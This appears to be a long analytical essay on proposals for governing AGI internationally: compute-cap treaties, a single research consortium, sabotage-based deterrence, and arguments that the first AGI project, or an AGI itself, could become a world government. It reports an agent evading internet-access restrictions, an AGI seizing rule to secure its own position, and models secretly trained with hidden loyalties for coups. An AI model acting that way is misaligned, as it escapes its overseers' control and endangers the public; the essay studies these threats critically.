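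The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing in detail how governments would monitor everyone's chips but giving the deal no real procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because someone would have to decide when AI was safe enough to continue. If the treaty required consensus, either government could prolong the halt indefinitely. If a joint commission could decide by majority, it would have more power over the two countries than any body they have ever joined. The scenario ends with people handing control to AI systems once they are certain that the systems are fully aligned, meaning that they reliably have the goals people intend. An agreement between two governments would then have prepared the way for an authority much stronger than itself, and people might not be able to reverse the decision.

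### One laboratory for the world

Other plans would let the research continue in one place. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development, keep the consortium highly secure and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrow AI systems. The plan is close to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would also have done the dangerous work itself in place of individual states.

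*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a moratorium that such a consortium could use. It sets the same upper limit as the later MIRI draft, 10²⁴ operations, and requires states to regulate systems above 10²¹. But it bans possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit by mid-2025. A government that ratified Miotti's text today would therefore have to order companies to switch off most of the leading AI systems, unless the parties first raised the limit.

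Enforcement in Miotti's treaty is weaker than its ban. States would report their own large collections of chips, promise to negotiate access for independent evaluators, and settle disputes by negotiation. They would report suspected projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any action. The treaty also commits them to negotiate in good faith over a new agency with much greater powers.

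That agency would enforce the treaty through inspections, adjust the limits on everyone else's computing power and study how to control powerful AI. It could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, so it would be judging its own research. An agency that had spent years and billions on a system would have a reason to find it safe. Governments could reduce this danger by giving the research and the judgement to separate bodies, as they often do when they license medicines.

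*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, also includes a single multinational body for frontier research, but it begins with measures that individual countries should adopt at once. If carried out correctly, this first phase should prevent anyone from building a superintelligence for twenty years. The second phase would set up international institutions, mainly to keep the controls from collapsing when countries quarrel or somebody develops AI in secret. Scientists would turn to building powerful AI that stays under human control only after these two phases. The order makes sense because governments can already regulate their own companies without waiting for a treaty.

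A research monopoly would remove the pressure to hurry, but it would not by itself solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. The consortium might reasonably go a little beyond the cap on computing power if the cap is low enough to leave a margin of safety, but it should obey the cap if the limit is already close to the danger. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the pros and cons of a joint project and includes a plain-English draft treaty for one.

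### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, distrust both approaches. They argue that states will not honour a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the same hazardous abilities that would trigger it. They also think that a national project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke an attack, and that few policymakers are interested in an international monopoly like the Baruch Plan.

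Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to restrain states. Suppose China learns that the United States is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, China may be destroyed, and if they keep control, they may be able to dominate China. Either way, China has a strong reason to wreck the project first, and the United States would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe it already exists and could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

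The attacks would escalate in steps. A government would first spy on developers, then secretly corrupt a training run or steal the trained model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers could not protect themselves cheaply. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

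This differs from nuclear deterrence because a saboteur has to find the project, decide that it is dangerous and disable it before it succeeds. A country with missiles at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to discover the enemy's plan beforehand. Waltz's conditions for nuclear deterrence, such as weapons that survive a first strike, do not cover the need to find and stop a project in time.

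Hendrycks and colleagues set their own conditions for deterrence. Each government must know that its rivals are willing to attack, and what would provoke them. States should build data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They must keep large numbers of chips away from governments or groups that might not respond to threats. They also need to distinguish a data centre being used in a bid for dominance from one running a chatbot, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, which governments could demand from one another under threat of sabotage. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a facility complied, without revealing its secrets.

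Detection is a weak point. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that AI systems doing AI research might compress ten years of progress into one. At that speed, a rival that discovered the project a month late would have missed ten months of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that spying would work because most AI companies now have poor security, but a government that expected sabotage would presumably improve it. Secret sabotage helps to prevent a diplomatic crisis, but it may not deter. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realise that it had been attacked, and so not learn to fear another attack.

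Governments would also need to agree on what provokes an attack. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, and no single improvement may seem worth a war. A developer could therefore approach superintelligence through steps that each look tolerable. A government could also call a rival's harmless system destabilising and sabotage it for commercial reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

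A missile strike on a data centre near Beijing or in Texas could escalate, because it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, whatever its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. If they are wrong, a government would have to choose between letting a rival's project continue and risking a war. The rival would know this, and might gamble that the government would back down.

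These doubts compound. Suppose a state planning a secret project thinks its rivals have an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time, a 70 per cent chance of daring to attack if they notice, and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if they attack. The project would then have about a 55 per cent chance of surviving. Even if all three chances were 95 per cent, it would have a 14 per cent chance. A state that valued winning highly enough might accept either figure. Deterrence would probably delay a race, which could be valuable, but it would not meet MIRI's demand that nobody ever build superintelligence.

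MAIM creates no institution above states. It gives each great power something like a veto over its rivals' most ambitious AI projects. Countries that lack the means of sabotage get no veto. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* tries to correct this by combining sabotage with an international body that controls computing power. That body and every participating country could each halt dangerous AI work anywhere. This would protect small countries, but it would also let a single reckless government stop AI work that everyone else considered safe.

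### The designs compared

Monopoly here means that only one institution may develop the most advanced AI.

| Design | Monopoly | Inspection | Veto | Use of force | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (Scher and colleagues) | No, advanced development stops | Foreign inspectors at all large clusters | United States and China | Sanctions first, then disruption by other means | Keep their data centres, need approval to train larger models |
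| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | No, joint slowdown | About 99% of AI computing power | Unclear | Each side can destroy the other's computing hardware | Must reveal how they train AI |
| Compute cap (Miotti) with MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Yes | States report their own chips, outside checks to follow | Only in the Security Council | Mostly left to each state | Banned above the cap |
| Sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, rivals prevent one | Spying, then inspections under threat | In effect, any state able to sabotage | Cyberattacks, possibly bombing | Become targets for foreign states |

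The research monopoly comes closest to a supranational authority over everyone, at least once Miotti's proposed agency exists. The MIRI treaty would create such an authority for most countries but exempt the two strongest. Neither would be a world state, since countries would keep their armies and the authority would not control taxes, borders or most other laws. Both plans resemble the authority proposed in 1946 much more than the world government that Einstein and Russell wanted.

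The treaty and sabotage plans are more alike than their supporters suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues need inspectors to make sabotage accurate, and they write that states will break treaties without force behind them. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in known places partly so that other countries can disable them if a government cheats. In both plans, inspectors gather evidence and a great power carries out the threat. The treaty adds agreed limits, which would make it much clearer when an attack was justified.

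### What happens as the hardware gets cheaper

All these plans are easier to carry out while dangerous AI needs large data centres. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, an authority would have to lower its limits equally fast. A limit of 16 H100 chips for an unregistered cluster would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. After six years it would be about the power of a games console. A single discovery could also force a large cut at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, which would take the limit from 16 chips to two.

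An authority founded to watch data centres would then have to watch homes, as officers would in Bostrom's imagined world where nuclear bombs are easy to make. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible, so they would restrict research instead. Members would have to prevent research that made general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, helped developers spread training across hidden sites, or produced better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, though work on medical diagnosis and other specific uses could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research, and American and Chinese officials could interview them.

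How long the controls last depends on how large a safety margin they start with and how quickly it shrinks. Suppose a dangerous system needs *m* times as much computation as a hidden cluster can supply, and that this need falls by a factor of *g* each year. The margin then lasts log *m* ÷ log *g* years. If a dangerous system needs a thousand times as much computation as 16 H100s can do in two years, and *g* is 3, the margin lasts a little over six years. If the research ban reduced *g* to 1.5, it would last 17 years. To reach the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, *g* would have to fall to about 1.4. Nobody knows the value of *m*, but a treaty meant to last for decades would clearly have to cover research too.

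The research ban might work well enough to keep the authority small. Progress has been fast partly because companies spend enormous sums and run large experiments, which the treaty would stop. But determined people could continue on permitted hardware, and secret research is harder to find than a data centre. If secret research succeeded, the authority would have to extend its powers or accept a growing risk. In the MIRI draft, only the United States and China could block an extension. The other members would have no vote, even though an extension would affect their laboratories and perhaps their homes.

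### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to far less than these plans propose. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Reuters reported that month. The channel resembles the hotline, one of the least demanding provisions in Miotti's treaty. Neither country agreed to limit training or to allow inspections of its data centres.

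Four days later Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it in September 2026 as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to hold a company to it. Earlier that month, the Associated Press reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had briefed the UN Security Council on AI's dangers.

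Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and its competitors don't have to pause.

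On Deudney's scale these steps are reform at most, since they leave states and companies in charge of what they build. They could still be a beginning. Scher and colleagues propose to reach their treaty in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make AI work more transparent, and a dialogue between the two main powers would be one such measure. But the talks on atomic energy ran from 1946 to 1949 without producing an agreement. If AI methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years of similar talks governments would be trying to control systems that need only a twenty-seventh of the computation they need now.

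## The claim that the first AGI project could become a world government

The plans for treaties and sabotage depend on governments acting before anyone builds superintelligence. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar ask what might happen if nobody stops the race. They argue that the first project to build AGI might grow into a world government. Einstein and Morgenthau thought the bomb made a world government necessary, but governments would still have had to create it. AI, by contrast, might produce one even if nobody needed or wanted it.

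The research organisation Forethought published the original version, *AGI and World Government* (2026), with a notice that it is closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications and that there are no current plans to develop it further. MacAskill and Hadshar call their recommendations weakly held. They ask only which arrangements look better if one takes this scenario seriously, and accept that other considerations could favour different ones. For example, they want a government to lead the project, but governments face fewer checks than companies and might be worse at keeping an AI under control.

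### From a research project to a government

MacAskill and Hadshar assume that alignment succeeds, so the AGI reliably does what its makers intend. The makers must then write down their intentions in what developers call a constitution or model specification. No document covers every case, and somebody must be able to change it. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would control the AGI and every later system the AGI helped build.

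The next step is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI. If the explosion were large enough, the project would soon have a superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine the project automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, building an army very quickly, disarming other powers without bloodshed and stopping anyone else from developing superintelligence. They admit that this is speculative. Unless others checked it quickly, the project would become what Bostrom calls a singleton and would decide what happened to everyone else, including whether to give power back, for instance by publishing the model.

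How likely the first AGI project is to become a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project needs from outsiders. A project would have to bargain with chip suppliers unless it could keep improving its software on the chips it already had. MacAskill has become less confident in the claim. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he says he now gives more weight to the possibility that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted. He also now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

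The chances also depend on who builds the AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it or take it over. A state has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the model. A coalition of states would be hardest to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might include the whole semiconductor supply chain.

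Each step is open to doubt. If alignment fails, the board does not control the AI, which may take the top position itself. If an insider has secretly made the AGI loyal to himself, the board has only formal authority. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI contradicts the idea of disarming other powers without bloodshed, since a country with hidden missiles could still destroy the project's cities.

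A large lead does not always produce world government. The United States did not try to rule the world while it alone had the bomb. But its arsenal was small and its public was tired of war, and a superintelligence running an army without human soldiers would not face those limits. A project might also take over gradually, through decisions that each seemed defensible. For example, if it feared that a careless rival would lose control of an AI, it might sabotage that rival, and then it would have to keep watching everyone else who might try to build one.

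### Who should run the project

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments to lead the first AGI project because company boards were not designed to hold political power. An AGI built by a company might obey its chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. Even if that didn't happen, the largest shareholders would govern the world. They also expect a government to seize a private project once it became powerful enough, and they think a public project planned in advance would be better than one put together in haste.

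Effective Altruism Forum commenter damc4 replied that officials who controlled an AGI would probably use it for themselves, just as executives would. Elected governments work tolerably well, but nobody has tested them when the people in office could seize so much power so quickly. He would rather train AI on many small computers with many owners. This might prevent a tyranny, but inspectors could not watch so many computers, so loss of control would be harder to prevent.

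*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* also opposes nationalisation. It would leave development to government-regulated companies open to investors from around the world. Foreigners could then share in the profits without a new international body. But their shares would give them little protection against a company, or a government, that had a decisive strategic advantage.

The case for a multilateral project rests on a simple model in which there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If the leaders of *n* countries would all have to collude to make the project autocratic, the chance falls to 0.2^*n*, which is 0.16 per cent for four countries. This assumes that the leaders' impulses are independent, but authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another. If there were a 5 per cent chance of an authoritarian wave that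 affected all four leaders, the risk would be about 5 per cent, more than thirty times as high.

MacAskill and Hadshar also think a coalition's project is the most likely kind to become a world government, so their advice makes the scenario they worry about more probable. They could reply that it also makes the scenario much less dangerous. If a single country's project has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a world government and a coalition's has 50 per cent, the chance of a world autocracy is 6 per cent for the single country. For the coalition it is about 2.5 per cent even with the correlated leaders, and under 0.1 per cent with independent ones. Someone who thinks any world government would be a disaster should still prefer a single country's project, or better, a company's.

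MacAskill and Hadshar would limit control to democracies. They think the United States would never give up enough power for a global democracy, and that demanding one might lead it to build AGI alone. They also think that extending control to everyone would add little moral value. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone multiplies it by only about ten. This is a reasonable argument about representing a variety of moral views, but a poor one about fairness, because most of humanity gains a say only in the second step.

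MacAskill and Hadshar's most controversial argument is that including every country in the project might make authoritarian rule more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. The survey did not include China or Russia, so it is better evidence about India, Kenya and Mexico, which hold competitive elections, than about the authoritarian states that MacAskill and Hadshar most want to keep from power.

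MacAskill and Hadshar would give each country a fixed share of the votes. After AGI, a country might increase its population very quickly with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children, so allocating votes by current population would let the fastest-growing country take over. Giving every country one vote would be unfair, since the people of about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. Fixed shares weighted by size would avoid that, but would become unfair as populations changed. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this, which is one reason they want the first arrangements to be temporary.

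Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter on the forum, pointed out that the worry about population growth also applies within democracies, where the fastest-growing faction could win. He also doubted that national governments would check one another. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so parties might organise across borders to take control of the whole coalition. The coalition would then have a single point of failure, and he preferred institutions that could survive several failures at once. This objection is stronger than the possibility of a bad leader, because it gives a reason to expect the members to fail together.

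### The satellite precedent

MacAskill and Hadshar take the idea of a temporary arrangement from Intelsat, an international organisation that ran the world's communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States was well ahead in satellite technology in the early 1960s and could have built the system alone, but chose to share it, partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. The United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964, only two years after Congress authorised the project.

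Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and the rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. If the members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after sixty days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The satellites reached every continent by 1969. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40 per cent and taking management away from the American company that had run the system.

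In Forethought's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", which MacAskill wrote, the nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AGI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

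MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the project's computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. These measures are better than a promise, but they would work only while the United States needed those data centres and had no copy of the model elsewhere.

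The promise to renegotiate is the weakest part of the comparison. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could accept a poor deal and wait for a better one. A large intelligence explosion would instead increase the AGI project's lead. MacAskill's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the project might have had a decisive strategic advantage for years, in which case nobody could make its leaders give up power. Forethought recognises that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if its dominance were growing, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with such an advantage.

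### What the excluded countries would do

The Americans kept the Intelsat negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would stall them. This did little harm, because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic and the rival system that the Soviet Union launched in 1971 remained small. A country left out of an AGI project might lose its independence, so it would have much more reason to resist than the Soviet Union had.

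MacAskill and Hadshar warn that outsiders who expected the project to become a world government might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. They therefore propose that the project offer outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Under MacAskill's draft, countries that refrained from training very large models without permission would receive a share of the profits, access to AI services, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off all other countries from AI-related trade.

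China could join as a non-founding member by buying votes, and MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. But even if China bought every vote on sale, it could not block a major decision the founders agreed on, because together they would hold 67 per cent of the votes. The Soviet Union refused similar terms in 1946 because it expected the Americans to run the atomic authority. China would have even more reason to refuse, because this body might become a world government.

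China would have to believe the assurances even though it may soon be unable to punish anyone for breaking them. A promise to respect its sovereignty means little if the project becomes strong enough to ignore it, and China's best chance to attack would come before then. Giving China a switch to shut the project down would be more convincing, but it would amount to a veto, and MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. Any reassurance that satisfied China would probably give it more control than they want. They could fairly answer that a US-only project would frighten China at least as much.

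### A convention before the explosion

MacAskill has also proposed a convention where countries could negotiate while they still have some bargaining power. The proposal is part of the series on international AGI projects that Forethought published in January 2026. The convention would begin when experts, guided by technical benchmarks, investment and economic data, judged that an intelligence explosion was about to start. The United States would have promised in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

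The delegates would draft treaties on the issues the intelligence explosion would soon make urgent: limits on AI, new weapons, the ownership of resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. MacAskill wants the date to be late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously, but early enough for threats to withhold equipment, or even to use nuclear weapons, to still be effective. This is a sensible way to address the problem of assurances, since outsiders would bargain before the leader became too strong to resist.

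A month is very little time, given that the interim Intelsat agreements took two years and the permanent ones took four, on a much easier subject. MacAskill replies that governments could do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with new constitutions, and could extend the pause. He concedes that the plan would help only if the explosion took months or a few years and the leading country was more than a month ahead. He also expects the United States would still make the final decisions. Afterwards, it might have enough power to ignore the treaties. MacAskill's first answer to this problem is that it may choose to follow them anyway.

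### An AI that rules in its own name

MacAskill and Hadshar imagine people governing the world through an AGI, but Ira Straus, a federalist who writes for the Center for War/Peace Studies (CWPS), expects the AGI itself to govern. His *AI will create a World Government* (2025) starts from the nuclear-age argument that people invent means of destruction faster than they learn to control them. He thinks that more than a century of campaigning for a federal world government has failed, and that the dangers now include self-replicating nanotechnology and artificial "mirror" organisms built from reversed molecules. He sees AI as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt that might bring these other technologies under control.

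In his account, an AGI would rewrite and improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. It would then set up a world government to stabilise the world and secure its own position. CWPS's *Four Pillars for Research on AGI* (2026) adds that only a powerful world government could stop the race with China, and that the first AGI would "establish the world government we would have needed to slow its emergence". Straus agrees with Morgenthau that people need a world state but cannot create one, and he hopes that an AGI will create it for them.

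Straus thinks this government could be unusually free. Federalists have long wanted world law to apply to individuals, because punishing a whole country means war. That idea looks outdated if one person, or a microscopic device, can cause a catastrophe. But an AGI could watch closely enough to stop such threats individually and leave everyone else alone. Straus admits that the same powers could produce a worse totalitarianism than any before, and suggests that the government might be both free and totalitarian.

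He doubts that programmers can fix the AGI's values in advance, since it would rewrite them, so he thinks people would have to persuade it. They could argue, for example, that different voices would help it notice its own mistakes, or that questions such as what is good in itself are still open and need more than one kind of mind. He calls this relationship federalism rather than democracy, because equal votes between such unequal beings would seem absurd. He discusses, for example, Tony Czarnecki's model of a council of people with enhanced brains whose joint decisions the AGI would respect.

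This is federalism only in a weak sense. Members of an ordinary federation can withhold taxes, soldiers or obedience, but the humans in Straus's scenario could only offer arguments, which the AGI would judge. It might also get its second opinions from other AIs it had built. People would already have lost control of the AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar list a takeover by a misaligned AI as a separate outcome that their argument does not cover, and Straus gives little reason to think his AGI would be aligned.

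CWPS nevertheless argues for accelerating AI research, both to reach AGI before China does and because, in its view, only AGI can overcome the other threats to humanity. It also calls on researchers to work out which human values would survive when the AGI rewrites itself, a problem it has not solved. Accelerating AI research would leave them less time to solve it.

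## The objection that a world authority could become a permanent despotism

Straus would accept rule by an AGI because he thinks humanity has run out of other ways to survive. Opponents of world government object that a ruler whom nobody can remove or escape would also be a catastrophe, an argument they were making long before AI became a common worry.

### Kant's warning

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this objection in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In its *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he granted that independent states live in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them. He still preferred that condition to merging the states under one power, because laws "always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". He thought a universal monarchy would become "a soulless despotism", stifle the seeds of good and then fall into anarchy. He wanted peace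 to come from a balance among keenly competing states, and he expected trade to give them reasons not to fight.

Kant also thought that a good constitution could govern even a race of devils, provided they were intelligent, by setting their selfish aims against one another. But he thought the world was too large to govern this way. In the eighteenth century, orders took weeks to cross an empire, and distant governors could ignore them. His warning is therefore partly reassuring, because a world despotism would be too weak to last. Fast communications have already undermined that reassurance, and AI could remove it by enforcing the law as firmly in a remote village as in the capital.

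In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), the law professor Ilya Somin objects that people could not leave a world government, so the threat of emigration would not restrain its rulers. The Cato Institute's version of the essay adds that voters would understand even less about a world government than about their own. These are good objections to a government that runs people's lives, but they matter less for a body that only limits AI training, because few people would emigrate to escape a cap on computer chips.

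### Caplan's mechanism

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worried about a world despotism that would not collapse. His chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan wrote that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

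Caplan says the best thing about these totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last. Hitler's regime lost a war after less than thirteen years in power. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to return to normal life under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

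Caplan thinks the answer depends on succession. A dictator may believe in his ideology until he dies, but his successors may not. In a draft he quoted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan describes the resulting dilemma. A totalitarian state could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it let them learn from abroad, they would discover how much better other countries were doing, and some would lose faith in the ideology. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no other countries to learn from or fall behind.

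The end of the Soviet Union fits this account well, since Gorbachev's advisers had spent years exchanging ideas with Western colleagues. North Korea fits it less well. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, puts the Kim family's rule at 76 years. Power has passed from father to son twice in that time, despite a much richer South Korea next door. The Kims seem to have accepted falling behind, and nuclear weapons now protect them from invasion. A regime can evidently survive comparison with other countries for a long time, so removing that comparison may matter less than Caplan thinks.

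The mechanism explains why a totalitarian world government would last, but not why a world government would become totalitarian. Caplan attributes that change to fear. According to an older version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he sees fascism and communism as movements that believed the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices and total control could overcome. A movement to save humanity from climate change or engineered diseases might come to believe the same.

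Herb Kahler, a commenter on the 2005 post, replied that a world government would take away a despot's usual excuse, the foreign enemy. But an authority founded to prevent a catastrophe could replace that enemy with anyone it suspected was about to cause one.

### What Caplan's estimate rests on

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours also quotes his estimates for particular circumstances, which vary most with the number of countries. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if that number does not fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality makes much less difference, with estimates of 3 per cent if parents remain free to use it as they wish and 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively.

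These figures imply that Caplan thought a single world state fairly unlikely. Let *q* be the chance that the number of countries falls to one, and suppose for simplicity that otherwise it does not fall at all. Then

0.25*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*) = 0.05,

which makes *q* about 20 per cent. If the number might also fall without reaching one, and that carries a risk above 0.1 per cent, *q* must be smaller.

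The difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent does not measure the effect of founding a world authority, because the futures with only one country include those in which a totalitarian state has conquered all the others. A union formed by treaty would presumably be safer than one formed by such a conquest, although a tyrant might capture it later.

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, and that he had never lost sleep over a totalitarian future. He feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the rationale for world government. His case therefore depends on the other dangers being small as well as on unification being risky. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everybody can accept everything he says about totalitarianism and still want an authority above states.

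### Fear as a path to power

The investor Peter Thiel has made a similar argument in religious terms. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that people's default answer to existential risks is world government, whether to control nuclear weapons or to monitor every computer for dangerous AI. He suggested that the Antichrist, whom he imagines as a world tyrant, would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He linked this to the nuclear age by citing a 1940s film, *One World or None*, which has the same title as the 1946 collection by Einstein, Bohr and others.

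Thiel is right that fear can make people accept powers they would otherwise refuse, and that someone who wants those powers has a reason to encourage the fear. But neither point shows whether the danger is real. The campaign after 1945 also counts against him, because the fear was intense and well founded, yet it produced neither a world government nor a tyranny. Governments mostly reacted by building more bombs. Douthat pointed out that Thiel's Antichrist might use the surveillance and military technology that Thiel invests in. A tyrant needs such tools as well as a frightened public, and companies and governments may build them for different reasons.

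### What AI would add

Past tyrants needed many people to help them. The East German secret police relied on well over 100,000 informers, who could lie, get bored or feel sorry for their neighbours. AI systems could read messages and watch cameras without any of these weaknesses. 80,000 Hours adds that better lie detectors might expose conspirators before they could organise. But encrypted messages and mobile phones also make it easier to organise resistance, and nobody knows whether technology will help tyrants or their opponents more.

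AI could also replace the people who might refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out in Gultasli's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that civil servants can question doubtful orders or carry them out slowly. Developers could build AI systems for "complete obedience", and a ruler who commanded enough of them would not need anybody's cooperation.

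Finally, AI could solve the problem of succession, which Caplan considered the main weakness of totalitarian states. A dictator could give an AI system control of the army, the police and the computer networks, and tell it to pursue his aims after his death. 80,000 Hours suggests that he could make many copies of the system and use error-correcting software to stop its goals from changing. This would produce lock-in, a political outcome that nobody can reverse.

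A dictator who relied on AI would first have to solve alignment, or he too would lose control of it. Progress on alignment therefore reduces the danger of losing control but makes despotism easier to bring about. An authority meant only to prevent loss of control might welcome every advance in alignment, even though the same advance could make its own officials much more dangerous.

### How a small group could seize power

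*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. According to Forethought's summary, the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and coups could happen even in established democracies.

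One way a leader could become a despot is by replacing people with AI systems loyal to him personally. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar gave the example of a head of state who puts such systems into the armed forces, then cancels elections and stays in office.

A second route is to hide the AI's loyalty. The chief executive of an AI company could train its models to serve him secretly and then sell them to the government. Officials would think they controlled the systems until he decided to use them. A third route requires no special loyalty in the AI. If only a few insiders have access to the most capable systems, those insiders can use them to plan, persuade people and design weapons until they are strong enough to take over.

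Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A world authority could easily follow some of this advice. If it belonged to many governments, for example, each could have access to its systems and monitor the others. But an authority that allowed only one laboratory to develop advanced AI, as in the MAGIC proposal, would have only one supplier. A secret loyalty planted there could spread to every system the authority used, and nobody outside would have equally capable AI to help look for it.

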